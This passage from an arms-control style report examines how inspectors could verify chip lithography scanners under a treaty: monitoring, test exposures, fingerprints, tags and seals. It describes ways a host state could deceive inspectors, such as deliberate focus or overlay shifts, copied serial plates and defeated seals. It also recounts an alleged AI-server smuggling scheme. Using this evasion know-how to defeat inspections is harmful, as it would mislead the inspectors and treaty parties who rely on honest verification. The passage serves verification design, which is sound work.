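The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran went much further. A gas centrifuge separates uranium isotopes by spinning a thin-walled tube called a rotor, and some designs join several tubes with flexible sections called bellows. Iran agreed to give the IAEA an inventory of every rotor tube and bellows, report all changes, and let inspectors count and number them for 20 years. It also declared the machines that made these parts and let the agency monitor them continuously with cameras and seals. A scanner treaty would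 need very similar measures at a lens factory.

The system began work in January 2016 and continued after the United States withdrew from the deal in 2018. Iran stopped applying it on 23 February 2021. Under a temporary arrangement, the cameras kept recording, but Iran held the recordings and would hand them over only if the parties revived the deal. The IAEA hoped to use the recordings to rebuild its record.

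That hope faded in stages. In June 2021 an attack on a workshop at Karaj destroyed one of the IAEA's cameras, and Iran did not hand over the camera's recordings. In June 2022 Iran removed 27 cameras. That September the IAEA reported that any new baseline would take considerable time to establish and would be more uncertain the longer the gap in monitoring lasted. It later reported that it had lost continuity of knowledge about the production and inventory of centrifuges, rotors and bellows, and that this could not be restored.

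The damage from such a gap depends on what the plant could have made in the meantime:

possible unrecorded machines = maximum output per month × months without monitoring

The hypothetical plant with six bays can finish 39 scanners a year. In a gap of 16 months, as long as the time between Iran's decision and the removal of the cameras, it could make 52 scanners that inspectors never saw. Component accounts might lower that maximum. A second count would also work better for scanners than for rotors, because a rotor fits in a van and a working scanner needs a cleanroom, but inspectors would be searching in a country that had just expelled them.

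Part of this loss was avoidable, because the only recordings were in Iran. Cameras at scanner plants could send an encrypted copy abroad every day, which the state and the treaty body could only unlock together. A state that withdrew could refuse to unlock the copies, but it couldn't lose or alter them.

### Where scanners differ from missiles and centrifuges

Missiles left Votkinsk whole, but a scanner leaves its plant in modules that technicians reassemble in the customer's fab. ASML sometimes skips part of the factory testing to save time and does the final tests at the fab. Inspectors at the factory gate would therefore see crates, and the scanner would be completed only at the fab, perhaps hundreds of kilometres away.

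A state could evade monitoring by sending lenses, stages and lasers straight from their makers to a fab, so that no scanner passed through the monitored plant. To prevent this, the treaty would have to treat a fab as an assembly plant whenever workers were installing a scanner there. The registry would issue the scanner's number at the site where the lens was first mounted in the frame. Inspectors would also return after installation to check that the machine contained the modules they had seen shipped.

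The small number of machines partly makes up for this. Iran had about 19,000 centrifuges in 2015, and a few missing rotors would have changed little. Inspectors could examine all 20 scanners that Aishengna reportedly plans for 2027, and they would need to, because a single missed machine could support large-scale chip production.

Short-notice visits would work better for prototypes than inspections at the gate. The EUV machine in Shenzhen may never leave its laboratory, so an inspector at the gate would learn nothing about it. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, the INF Treaty allowed 20 short-notice visits a year for three years, then 15 a year for five years and ten a year for five more. A handful a year would cover the few known institutes with prototypes. Inspectors would mainly check whether the machine had moved from test exposures to making chips, and deliveries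 of blank wafers and resist would help them tell.

### Why a state might accept or refuse

China would have good reasons to refuse inspectors. An engineer from a rival company could learn a lot from a plant's layout, its reject rate or the labels on its crates. Some of the organisations involved also do sensitive work for the state. The Changchun optics institute, for example, builds cameras for satellites as well as lenses for scanners. Lithography work might have to move into a separate building with its own exits before the government would admit inspectors.

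The declared list of suppliers could be the biggest obstacle. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026), the committee version of the MATCH Act, states that toolmakers in adversary countries should not benefit from American or allied technology or components. It also directs officials to consider whether parts such as deep-ultraviolet light sources and optics are chokepoints. A truthful Chinese declaration of component plants and their foreign suppliers would give those officials much of the information they need. The treaty could forbid parties to use declarations for sanctions, but officials who had read the list would still know what was on it. A safer arrangement would let inspectors read supplier names on site and report only the totals.

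States have sometimes agreed to share sensitive information. Baker points out that nearly all states disclosed their nuclear energy sites, and that the United States and the Soviet Union even told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. Each did so because it wanted the same information from the other. A scanner treaty could let China post its own inspectors at the gates of ASML and Zeiss, if the Dutch and German governments agreed. If the inspectors stayed outside, as they did at Votkinsk, they could count the machines leaving the factory but would not get close to the technology.

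A verified count could also protect China from exaggerated estimates. Press reports support estimates of five to 17 new machines for 2026, and a cautious rival will plan for 17. This argument is weaker if China wants others to overestimate its progress.

Access to foreign tools and service is probably the strongest incentive. Chinese chipmakers still prefer ASML's scanners, and a machine serviced by its maker will usually run better and longer than one its owner maintains alone. Scher and colleagues suggest access to AI infrastructure as a reward for joining their agreement. Access to chipmaking tools could work the same way, but it would also add to the capacity that needs monitoring under the treaty.

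A government would probably accept annual declarations first, exit monitoring later and inspectors in the cleanroom last, if at all. Nuclear verification developed similarly, and Baker finds that all of its strongest systems followed weaker ones. But factories would keep building scanners during the weaker stages. If a country built 20 a year, three years of declarations alone would leave inspectors with 60 scanners to verify after the fact.

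### The MATCH Act and service visits

American law may soon limit what Washington could offer. The Netherlands and Japan currently let their companies service equipment in advanced Chinese fabs, even types they may no longer sell there, as ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* explains. American toolmakers are barred from doing so. The MATCH Act would press allies to adopt the American restrictions and would extend US controls to the companies of any ally that did not.

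A House committee has softened the bill that would restrict servicing. The original text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *MATCH Act* (2026) would have required licences for servicing at listed fabs "with a licensing policy of denial", which amounts to a ban. AIP's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act of 2026* (2026) records that the bill reached the House on 2 April and passed its committee on 22 April. The committee version would require a licence for each service job but doesn't explicitly tell officials to refuse it. A later clause would have officials certify that they review these applications "under the same standard", which probably means the presumption of denial that applies to exports.

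In early December 2026 the MATCH Act was close to passing. Unnamed people cited in Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* said congressional leaders had agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for half a century. Eastland also reports that companies would need American permission to service restricted tools but would not face an outright ban. The Dutch government opposes the MATCH Act on sovereignty grounds. Its prime minister, Rob Jetten, planned to raise it with President Trump at the G20 summit on 14 and 15 December, according to Arab News' *Dutch PM to discuss MATCH Act chipmaking export controls with Trump*.

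Supporters of the bill want the installed machines to wear out. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group, argues that ending service could make Huawei's existing fleet obsolete within a few years. If so, there would eventually be fewer working scanners to register. In the meantime, ASML's engineers would no longer see the machines, so the company would not learn which ones their owners had moved, modified or stripped for parts. It would still have its sales files and each machine's last known address.

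For a registry, this could matter more than anything Aishengna is doing, because China has far more imported scanners than domestic immersion machines. Once the imported machines had gone several years without service visits, inspectors would have to find and examine them almost as if China had built them.

Under a licence system, the outcome would depend on how many licences officials granted. Officials could also require repair engineers to confirm the machine's serial number, location and main modules on every visit, which would keep the vendor's record current. Chinese fabs might object to repair staff who report to Washington, and turn to local engineers instead. They would have less reason to object if their own government had accepted the same checks in a treaty.

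The bill would also make it harder to offer China new tools in exchange for inspections. ChinaTalk notes that once the export controls were law, no future president could lift them alone. To offer China new immersion scanners, a president would need Congress to change the law or would have to wait for it to expire, which would happen after five years under the committee version. The administration could still grant service licences at its discretion, so these may be the most that an American negotiator could promise in return for access to Chinese scanner plants.

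## What can test exposures reveal about an undocumented tool?

Inspectors can examine a scanner to establish its wavelength and whether it uses immersion. But they can't judge overlay or throughput until the machine runs, so they would need a test exposure, which is a supervised run of an agreed pattern. No arms control treaty appears to have used test exposures on lithography machines, though toolmakers and their customers run very similar tests whenever a fab accepts a new scanner.

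### What acceptance tests measure

Openbare Verkopen's *Configuration Specifications Freescale Steppers FPA-2000i1* (2024), from a Belgian auction site, shows how thorough the commercial version can be. It covers an old Canon stepper that prints half-micrometre features. Engineers tested focus, lens distortion, stage movement and overlay, running many of the tests on five wafers, and recorded each result beside its limit. They stated overlay as the average error plus three standard deviations, a figure that nearly all individual errors stay below. On one wafer, the average error between two resist patterns was 10 nm and three standard deviations were 42 nm, for a total of 52 nm against a limit of 80 nm.

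The engineers also measured how well the stepper matched a reference wafer from the customer, ON Semiconductor. The results ranged from 29 to 111 nm, depending on the wafer, the direction and the alignment method, and all were within the 140 nm limit. An inspector who took a single reading could have been wrong by a factor of almost four.

Old test results are a poor substitute for a new test. HGP Auction's *ASML 1250B Lens Data Performance Summary* covers a used dry ArF scanner, with readings taken between 2005 and 2012. It gives no recent throughput figure, and a stage error of exactly zero is marked "not sure if accurate". The scanner's overlay to other machines, measured in 2012, looks better than its overlay to itself, measured in 2005. Engineers would expect the reverse, and the seven-year gap may explain the difference. A seller's file on an ASML machine has these problems, so inspectors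 should expect worse records from a factory that has made only five scanners.

### Running the test

Inspectors would bring the mask themselves, because a host could supply one whose lines are slightly out of place. The mask would carry sets of lines at several pitches and a grid of alignment marks, but no part of a real chip. The inspectors would also bring blank wafers, sealed bottles of resist, and reference wafers on which a well-documented scanner had already printed and etched marks. The host's staff would operate the machine while inspectors chose the order of the wafers and recorded every setting.

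The run begins with a wafer on which each patch gets a different combination of focus and dose, the amount of light that reaches the resist. Eleven focus settings and nine doses make 99 patches, which fill about one wafer. Nikon's *Options and Upgrades* lists a related test for its own scanners that prints patterns at varied focus to find the best setting and any tilt or curvature in the image. Inspectors measure the wafer's line widths with an electron microscope. In the usual kind of resist, too much light makes the lines thinner, and poor focus blurs them. The combinations that keep lines within about 10 per cent of their intended width make up the process window. Inspectors use the settings in the middle of that window for the rest of the test, including a search for the finest pitch that prints cleanly at every point in the patch.

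The microscope needs checking too. *Detecting and correcting SEM artifacts* (2021) compared measurements of the same wafer on six microscopes of the type fabs use and found that each had its own pattern of errors. Inspectors could correct for this by measuring a sample of known dimensions on the host's microscope before and after the test wafers.

Inspectors can measure how accurately a scanner aligns one layer with another, called its overlay, by having it print two layers of marks and measuring the distance between them. Raaijmakers (2021) describes how ASML does this with a seven-by-seven grid of marks in each patch. For its NXT:2050i scanner, ASML typically exposed 12 wafers in three batches, and its best results were 0.8 and 0.7 nm in the two directions. ASML reads the marks with the scanner's own alignment sensor, but inspectors would need a separate instrument because the host controls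 the scanner's software. They should also repeat the test, moving each wafer to the scanner's other wafer table between layers, since the tables never match perfectly and a busy fab may not use the same table for both layers.

To test overlay to another machine, the scanner prints its layer over the marks on the reference wafers. The error is usually larger than when one machine prints both layers, because two lenses distort the image differently and two stages place patches on slightly different grids. ASML ran a comparable test with six wafers, printing one layer on the NXT:2050i and the other on an EUV scanner, and got 1.2 nm at best. For a state with a few domestic scanners among many imported ones, the overlay between the two kinds indicates whether they can share work on one chip.

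Reference wafers need a layout that fits the tool being tested. Semiconductor Digest's *Expanding capabilities in existing fabs with lithography tool-matching* explains that older steppers print patches of about 22 by 22 mm, while scanners print patches of 26 by 33 mm. One solution is to have the stepper print patches of 16.5 by 26 mm, two of which exactly fill a scanner patch turned through 90 degrees. Inspectors in Zelenograd would need reference wafers with a similar layout, because the 350-nanometre stepper there also has a 22 mm patch.

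Inspectors can measure throughput by timing a run of a few hundred wafers, but the result means little without the settings. The Canon stepper had to process 50 wafers an hour with its tilt correction on, or 57 with it off. In Raaijmakers' account, ASML's Bart Paarhuis told the audience that "increasing throughput is quite easy," because engineers can shorten the time the scanner spends on sensor measurements or on bringing wafers to the right temperature. Overlay and focus then get worse, so inspectors should measure overlay on wafers from the timed run itself. Otherwise the registry might list a speed and an accuracy that the machine can't achieve at the same time.

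### From readings to a registry entry

Suppose inspectors test an immersion scanner that has no published specifications (the readings here are invented). The scanner prints lines cleanly at a pitch of 80 nm but not at 76 nm, so its finest half-pitch in a single exposure is 40 nm. Since the pitch cannot be smaller than wavelength / (2 × NA), and the wavelength is 193 nm, the lens must have a numerical aperture (NA) of at least 193 / (2 × 80) ≈ 1.21. The operator can't fake this result, because a lens with a lower aperture could not have printed the lines.

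For overlay to itself, inspectors read 49 marks in each of 20 patches on 12 wafers, which gives 11,760 readings in each direction. In the worse direction the average error is 0.6 nm and the standard deviation is 1.1 nm:

raw overlay = 0.6 + 3 × 1.1 = 3.9 nm

Some of that scatter comes from the measuring instrument. If repeated readings of one mark have a standard deviation of 0.3 nm, and the instrument's errors are independent of the scanner's, the scanner's own standard deviation is √(1.1² − 0.3²) ≈ 1.06 nm, and the corrected overlay is 3.8 nm. Differences between wafers contribute an uncertainty of 0.2 nm and the instrument's calibration contributes 0.3 nm, so the combined uncertainty is √(0.2² + 0.3²) ≈ 0.4 nm.

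| Property | Raw reading | Registry entry |
|---|---|---|
| Light | 193 nm, water under the lens | ArF immersion |
| Finest half-pitch, one exposure | 40 nm clean, 38 nm not | 40 nm |
| Numerical aperture | Calculated from the finest pitch | At least 1.21; host declares 1.35 |
| Overlay to itself | Average 0.6 nm, standard deviation 1.1 nm | 3.8 ± 0.4 nm |
| Overlay to reference wafers | Average 1.0 nm, standard deviation 1.8 nm | 6.3 ± 0.6 nm |
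| Throughput | 240 wafers in 130 minutes, including a 10-minute stop | 120 an hour while running, 111 overall |

The entry would also give the date, the software version, the dose and the number of patches per wafer. The 6.3 nm figure includes errors from the scanner that printed the reference wafers, so the registry would have to name that scanner.

An entry like this would provide information that press reports can't. The invented machine is somewhat worse than ASML's NXT:1950i, which had an overlay of 3 nm when it was introduced, according to Raaijmakers. The Financial Times compared the Yuliangsheng prototype to that model, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*. Few overlay figures for recent Chinese scanners are public. One is for SMEE's KrF scanner, a much less advanced machine, for which the government contract specified 15 nm, Tom's Hardware reports.

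### Making a good scanner perform badly

A test shows that a machine can perform at least as well as it just did, but it can't rule out better performance. A state that wants its scanners to look weak has many ways to spoil the result. For example, the operator could shift the focus by 50 nm, skip some alignment marks or make the stage pause between patches.

The operator could also make the tool look less capable by lowering the numerical aperture of its lens. RIT's *ASML PAS 5500 Operations Manual* describes a stepper whose numerical aperture users can set from 0.48 to 0.60. At the lowest setting, the finest possible lines are 25 per cent wider than at the highest. *Exposure tool control for advanced semiconductor lithography* (Matsuyama, 2015) reviews other adjustable features of scanners, including the shape of the light source and the correction of distortions caused by lens heating.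 If an operator switched off the heat correction, the image would worsen over the run, much as it might on a machine that really was poor.

Inspectors can catch the cruder tricks by looking at the pattern of errors. The overlay error at a point (x, y) on the wafer splits into parts:

error in x = shift + magnification × x + rotation × y + remainder

A fab routinely corrects shift, magnification and rotation errors, so only the error left after correction limits a well-run machine. If the operator of the invented scanner secretly added a constant shift of 5.4 nm, the average error would rise from 0.6 to 6 nm and the raw overlay would be 9.3 nm. But the standard deviation would still be 1.1 nm, and subtracting the average error would show that the machine can achieve about 3.3 nm. A cleverer operator would program a different random shift for every patch, which inspectors would have trouble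 distinguishing from errors caused by a poor stage.

A registry entry should record what the tool's hardware could do as well as what the tool did in the test exposures. For resolution, this means recording the wavelength and the maximum numerical aperture. If the host won't disclose the aperture, inspectors can assume 1.44, the refractive index of water and the upper limit for any lens working through water. HGP Auction's *ASML 1250B Spec Sheet* is a useful template for the hardware part of an entry, since it lists the laser's model, the type of Zeiss lens and the machine's serial number.

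Throughput also has a ceiling. Suppose the invented scanner's stage can scan at up to 0.6 metres per second. To expose one patch, it must travel the 33 mm of the patch plus the width of the slit of light. That is about 43 mm, which takes 0.07 seconds. If reversing and settling takes another 0.08 seconds, 96 patches need 14.4 seconds, and changing the wafer might add five more. The ceiling is then about 186 wafers an hour, compared with 120 in the test, and the treaty body should use the higher figure to put an upper bound on chip output.

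Fedasiuk and Torres of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank in Washington, make a similar proposal for export controls in *The Lithography Loophole* (2026). They would control machines by measurable properties (aperture, overlay, wavelength and immersion) rather than by the chips the buyer says it will make. Overlay works less well in a treaty than in an export rule, because a state under inspection may want its machine to show bad overlay, while an exporter has to advertise good overlay to sell its machines.

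Inspectors also cannot calculate the best overlay a tool could achieve from a list of its parts. The stage's position sensors put some limit on overlay, but calibration and software matter as much. For example, ASML found that as the mask moves, air pressure bends the pellicle, a thin film that protects the mask from dust, typically causing errors of 0.5 to 1 nm. According to Raaijmakers, ASML now predicts the bending from the mask's movement and corrects for it, with an error of 0.1 to 0.2 nm. Such an update would make a machine more accurate without changing any of the parts or serial numbers an inspector could check.

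Upgrades of this kind have already weakened export controls. Fedasiuk and Torres report that China bought immersion scanners legally and then upgraded them to make better chips. In December 2024 the US Commerce Department restricted licences for software that could unlock DUV machines for such upgrades, but Fedasiuk and Torres say Chinese engineers have reportedly kept writing their own. A registry would need to retest a tool after any change to its lens, stage, sensors or control software, and would need the right to test at short notice in case the owner didn't report a change.

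Inspectors can partly get around this by checking production wafers. A fab measures overlay on its product all the time, and it has no reason to run a scanner badly when the chips are for sale. If a scanner achieves 9 nm in the test but routinely achieves 4 nm on wafers in the storeroom, the registry should list 4 nm and inspectors should ask what happened in the test. The comparison requires access to chips that the fab may consider secret. It's also impossible for scanners that have never been used in production, which are the ones outsiders know least about.

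### Bad results from honest machines

Poor resist processing can spoil a test exposure even when the scanner works well. A separate machine, the track, coats the wafer with resist, bakes it, and develops it after exposure. A baking plate one degree too hot can change line widths by a nanometre or more. Inspectors can't avoid this by bringing pre-coated wafers, because many advanced resists deteriorate within hours in ordinary air. If the fab has a second track, they could run half the wafers through it. If the line widths improved, the scanner would not be to blame. Overlay is less sensitive to resist and baking than line width is, so inspectors can rely on it more.

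Unfamiliar materials cause similar trouble. A Chinese fab will have tuned its track to a particular resist, perhaps a domestic one, and the inspectors' resist may work badly until engineers have spent several days adjusting the recipe. The test should allow that time, and the host should be free to repeat the exposure with its own resist. The registry should record the better result, because the aim is to find out what the machine can do.

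An immature prototype is harder to assess because its print quality may change from day to day, as when the laser drifts or a bubble gets into the immersion water. Several runs over a few weeks would show the variation, and the registry could list the best and typical results with an expiry date. For a prototype that has not yet exposed a wafer, such as the EUV machine in Shenzhen, inspectors could measure only the power and stability of the light.

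### Tests for imprint and electron-beam tools

A nanoimprint tool has no projection lens, so inspectors can't test it by varying the focus. Its finest lines come from the template, and a test with the host's template would mostly measure how well that template was made. Inspectors would bring their own template and check things such as overlay, gaps where the liquid resist failed to fill the pattern, and damage to the template after hundreds of impressions. The tool can run faster if it gives the resist less time to spread, but this leaves more gaps. Inspectors would therefore have to count defects on wafers from the timed run, just as they would have to measure a scanner's overlay and speed in the same run.

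For an electron-beam tool, inspectors would bring a data file instead of a mask. A small sample of very fine lines would reveal little, because an operator can use a weak, narrow beam for the sample and would need a much stronger one to cover a wafer. The minimum writing time is:

time = charge needed per unit area × area exposed / total beam current

The test should cover a large, densely patterned area at one fixed current, and inspectors should measure line width, placement and writing time on that same area. The tool draws a pattern in small fields and moves the wafer between them, so inspectors would check whether lines meet at the field borders. They would also check whether the beam drifts over several hours. They should record the tool's maximum total current and number of beams, but an owner might raise either one later.

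### Scanner fingerprints

Test wafers may also help inspectors recognise an individual machine, because each scanner's lens and stage have their own errors, which affect line widths and overlay across the wafer. Engineers describe the lens errors with Zernike coefficients, which measure how much of each standard distortion, such as coma or astigmatism, the lens adds to the light.

Chipmakers know these differences well, mostly as a production problem. Semiconductor Engineering's *Variation Spreads At 10/7nm* quotes an engineer who says each EUV lens has its own "fingerprint", part of which changes over time. Another engineer, quoted in the same publication's *Unsolved Litho Issues At 7nm*, says immersion scanners cause the same difficulty when a fab has to move work from a broken machine to one with a different fingerprint. Semiconductor Digest reports that flaws in EUV mirrors can shift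 parts of a pattern by up to 3 nm, and that a mask designed to compensate would suit only one scanner.

Scanner makers supply some of this information to customers. Nikon (2008) describes a "Scanner Signature File", which contains a machine's lens aberrations, stray light and illumination for use in designing masks. An imported scanner's fingerprint could therefore already be on file abroad, whereas the test exposure would provide the first record of a domestic scanner's fingerprint.

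There is less evidence on stability. In *Optical proximity stability control of ArF immersion clusters*, engineers exposed wafers every week on ASML XT:1900i scanners and measured how line width varied with pitch, to show that the process stayed stable over time and across machines. Stability over time helps identify a scanner, but chipmakers also work hard to make their scanners similar, which makes identification harder. *Tool mismatch reduction using aberration map of the tools* (2025), a US patent, describes adjusting the Zernike coefficients of several scanners so that they print alike. A state could use the same adjustments to disguise a machine, or to make an unregistered scanner resemble a registered one.

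A scanner's printed pattern also changes when engineers readjust the lens or replace a wafer table during service. There seems to be no published study of whether anyone can still match a scanner to its old wafers after such work. ASML or a large chipmaker could find out without a treaty by printing the same pattern on 20 scanners before and after their next major service, then asking analysts to match the two sets of wafers without labels. Until someone does this, a matching fingerprint is weak evidence that the machine is the same, and a mismatch is a reason to check its service history. Inspectors would still need physical marks on the frame and lens.

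### How START exhibited missiles

The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START), which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1991, is a precedent for showing machines to a rival. It required each side to exhibit every type and variant of its long-range missiles within 45 days of the treaty's entry into force, and either side could do so earlier. Separate exhibitions covered bombers. FAS's *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Protocol on Inspections and Continuous Monitoring Activities* explains that the missile exhibitions were meant to confirm the dimensions each side had declared, and that the bomber exhibitions taught inspectors to recognise what they would see on later visits.

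The inspection protocol, which the Federation of American Scientists has posted online, gave the host a lot of control. The host chose the site, and its escorts showed inspectors where on each missile its own staff had taken the declared measurements. Inspectors could then measure the length and diameter themselves. They brought tapes, calipers and plumb lines, and had to measure each dimension at least twice, until two results agreed to within 1 per cent, according to an annex on the same website. At later inspections they measured at the same places.

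For some new mobile missiles, the host also had to show what its equipment could not do. If a new missile was small enough to fit in an older type's launch canister, either side could insist that the host show that neither missile could be launched from the other's canister. The owner of a dry scanner could similarly show that the lens has no fittings for water and that its aperture is too low for immersion.

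START's exhibitions succeeded partly because they measured a missile's length, diameter and, in disputed cases, weight, which are hard to fake. These correspond to a scanner's physical limits rather than its overlay. One exhibition was enough for each type of missile, and one might be enough to establish the lens design and stage speed of a scanner model. Overlay and throughput would need to be tested on every machine, since two scanners of the same model can differ and their owners may upgrade them separately.

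New START, which took effect in 2011, kept the exhibitions and set a 60-day deadline for weapons that neither side had exhibited under the earlier treaty, including the American B-2A bomber and the Russian RS-24 missile, according to Defence IQ's *Arms Control and International Security New START*. In November 2019, Russia showed American inspectors its new Avangard hypersonic glider over three days. Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces' *Russia shows Avangard system* (2019) at first described this as a gesture of goodwill, but then noted that Russia had apparently declared Avangard as a variant of an older missile, which made an exhibition compulsory. A commentary in The Moscow Times, *U.S. Inspection of New Russian Missile May Revive Stalled Arms Control Talks* (2019), inferred that Russia must have found a way to show how many warheads the system carried without revealing much about the glider.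 The commentary doesn't explain how, but the case suggests that a state will exhibit even a valuable new weapon if the treaty limits what inspectors may learn.

### Keeping the results confidential

A test exposure would reveal more about a tool than measuring it with a tape does. A competitor could learn from a full map of overlay errors how the stage vibrates and how well the lens maker polishes glass. START's rule on photographs suggests a compromise. The host took the pictures with its own camera at the inspectors' request, after the inspectors had checked through the viewfinder that the missile was in the frame. In a scanner test, the host's staff could likewise operate the microscope and the overlay instrument, while inspectors chose the measuring points and added samples whose dimensions only they knew.

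The raw readings could stay in the host country on a computer that both sides had examined and sealed. An agreed program would release only the figures for the registry, the split between correctable and remaining errors, and a score for how closely the fingerprint matched the previous one. The program would have to analyze the full readings, because inspectors who saw only a final figure of 9.3 nm could not tell that most of it was a deliberate shift.

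If the host kept the only copy of the readings, it might alter them before a dispute. To guard against this, the computer could give inspectors a cryptographic hash on the day of the test. The hash is a short code calculated from the data, and it would no longer match if anyone changed a single reading. Inspectors couldn't learn anything useful about the lens from it. Both sides could also seal the test wafers in a container and remeasure them if they later disagreed.

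## How could inspectors mark a tool so that it can be recognised later?

Inspectors would need a mark that the owner can neither copy nor transfer to another machine. The serial number plate fitted at the factory does not reliably identify a scanner, because a state could move the plate to another scanner or engrave a second one. Test exposures reveal error patterns, but these have been studied too little to replace the serial number.

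### Copied serial numbers on AI servers

Smugglers of AI servers have reportedly exploited this weakness already. In December 2024, The Information reported that smugglers who knew an inspection was coming had copied the serial numbers of servers already in China and attached them to other servers, according to *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, by the Washington think tank CSIS. Quartz's *Nvidia asked Supermicro and Dell how its advanced AI chips ended up* attributes the claim to one unnamed person close to the server maker Supermicro.

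The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, a press release of March 2026, summarises an indictment over servers that a company in Southeast Asia bought for about $2.5 billion. Prosecutors allege that the defendants diverted many of the servers to China and set out thousands of non-working replicas for the manufacturer's auditors. Before a Commerce Department inspection, one defendant and a broker allegedly used a hair dryer to move labels and serial-number stickers onto some of these replicas. *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026) dates that inspection to December 2025. The inspector never saw the real servers, according to The Next Web's *The dummy server and the chip war*.

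The defendant with the hair dryer, Ting-Wei Sun, pleaded guilty to four counts in October 2026 (Constantin 2026, *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*). Supermicro's co-founder Wally Liaw denies the charges, and the company is not a defendant.

A dummy scanner would fail a test exposure, so a state would more likely send a good scanner to a secret site and put its plate on an older machine of the same model. It could also give two scanners the same number and keep them in fabs that inspectors visit in different weeks.

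### Tags and seals

A tag identifies an object, while a seal shows whether someone has opened or moved it. If the tag on a scanner matches but a seal is broken, it is probably the same machine, but someone may have altered it. If the tag doesn't match, an intact seal gives little assurance, since it may be on the wrong machine.

Tags also make it easier to catch extra machines. Suppose a treaty issues 40 tags for 40 scanners and forbids scanners without one. An inspector who finds one untagged scanner has found a violation, even without counting the others. If a site holds 43 scanners, three of them untagged, and inspectors check ten at random, they have a 56 per cent chance of picking at least one of the three. If the extra machines instead carried copied serial plates, inspectors would detect the fraud only if they picked two machines with the same number. Neither method helps at a site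 that inspectors don't know about.

### Reflective-particle tags

The best-documented tag came from Sandia National Laboratories, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, which developed it for counting missiles. An inspector spreads clear resin full of tiny hematite crystals on the object and lets it harden. The crystals settle at random positions and angles, so they reflect lamplight in a pattern of bright spots that changes with the lamp's position. The inspector photographs these patterns at the first visit and again at later visits, and a computer compares the images.

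The reflective tag's design follows from four rules that Tolk, in *Reflective Particle Technology for Identification of Critical Components*, credits to his Sandia colleague Don Bauder. A counterfeiter can copy any pattern made to a design, as criminals did with the holograms on credit cards. They can also copy any surface feature well enough to pass at the magnifications inspectors can use in the field, and any flat pattern, however complicated. A random pattern with depth is the hardest to copy, because a forger would have to place thousands of crystals at the right positions and angles. Tolk adds that the resin must grip well enough to break into small pieces if anyone peels it off, which protects against someone moving the tag to another item.

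The more a cheat stands to gain, the stronger the tag needs to be. Tolk writes that for some systems an adversary might spend several million dollars to copy one tag. Scanners belong in that group because an advanced one costs tens of millions of dollars.

Gonzales, Wang and colleagues (2009), in *Reflective Particle Tag for Arms Control and Safeguards Authentication*, tested the matching software on 4,932 images of 244 tags. They compared one image of each tag with the whole collection, about 1.2 million comparisons in all. The software looked for features in the same relative positions in both images. When the tag and lighting were the same, it matched 45 per cent of the features on average and at least 3.28 per cent, with blurred photographs scoring lowest. When either differed, it matched at most 0.46 per cent. The researchers then added a rule that rejected any match requiring a large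 shift, rotation or change of scale between the images, and no false match passed it.

This is strong evidence that two tags won't look alike by accident. But the test did not include deliberate forgeries, and the software could not detect a small altered area on a genuine tag. Gonzales and colleagues planned to add that check later. Until it worked, an inspector would have needed a microscope to look for cuts and repairs.

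A second Sandia test examined the equipment as a whole. *Automated Reflective Particle Tag System for Physical Authentication* (Merkle, Horak and colleagues, 2010) reports 1,543 trials on three tags, with the camera removed and repositioned each time. The system completed 86 per cent of the trials and recognised the tag in all of those it completed. Most of the failures occurred because the software could not read the printed label beside the crystals, and the researchers recommended a barcode instead. With 14 per cent of readings failing, an inspector checking 40 scanners would have to repeat five or six, which would be inconvenient but wouldn't weaken the evidence.

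### Natural surface features

Inspectors could instead use irregularities already in the machine, such as the grain of a casting or the ripples in a weld. They would scan a small patch with a laser or microscope, store the image, and look for the same irregularities next time. The IAEA has used laser scanning in this way to recognise steel cylinders of uranium hexafluoride.

This approach leaves nothing behind that could contaminate a cleanroom, and the owner can't peel off the grain of a casting. But a determined state could copy the surface, according to Bauder's second rule, and wear or repainting could hide it. No published trial seems to have tested this on a scanner frame. Scanning two patches far apart would make copying harder and give inspectors a spare if one got scratched.

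### Identifiers on missiles

Sandia developed its tags with START in mind, but the treaty used a much simpler identifier. The U.S. Department of State's *Procedures Relating to Unique Identifiers*, an annex to START, defines an identifier as a non-repeating production number that the inspected country applies with its own technology. Only long-range missiles for mobile launchers needed one. Missiles that already existed when the treaty was signed needed a number only on the launch canister. Missiles that left the factory later needed one on the canister and one on the first stage, and the owner had to declare which canister belonged to which stage.

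New START, which expired in February 2026, extended the numbers to every long-range missile based on land or submarines and every heavy bomber. Its *Annex on Inspection Activities* forbade changing a number and let the host's escort choose where inspectors stood to read it.

These numbers have all the weaknesses of serial plates, but they were useful because each side could check them against other information. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Verification of New START* explains that Russia had to give 48 hours' notice before a missile left the plant, so that American satellites could watch. The two countries also exchanged data on where the missiles were and inspected the bases. A copied number would have had to be consistent with the notices, satellite images, location data and inspections.

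A scanner registry could cross-check numbers against shipping notices in the same way, but it would need a stricter standard. The Union of Concerned Scientists judged that any "militarily significant" breach of New START could be detected, a standard that allows for missing a missile or two among hundreds. A scanner treaty could tolerate far fewer misses, and satellites can't show what is inside a fab.

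### How seals work and how they fared in tests

A seal can be as weak as a thin wire, as long as nobody can open it and close it again without leaving a trace.

The IAEA's traditional metal seal is a small two-part cap that closes over the ends of a wire. Technicians record random marks inside the cap before issuing it, and inspectors later cut the seal off and send it to headquarters for comparison. The Cobra seal uses a loop of cable made of many optical fibres. Closing the seal cuts some fibres at random, so light shining through the cable makes a pattern that an inspector can photograph and check on site. The IAEA's electronic seal sends light pulses through a fibre loop and logs the time of every opening and closing. Inspectors can download the log or receive it over a network.

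Seals have a poor record in independent tests. In the 1990s and 2000s a team led by Roger Johnston at Los Alamos National Laboratory examined more than 100 types, from cheap plastic strips to electronic devices, including some used for nuclear materials. One person with easily available tools could defeat most of them within minutes. Expensive seals were not reliably better than cheap ones. Hands-on training for inspectors and small changes in procedure often helped considerably.

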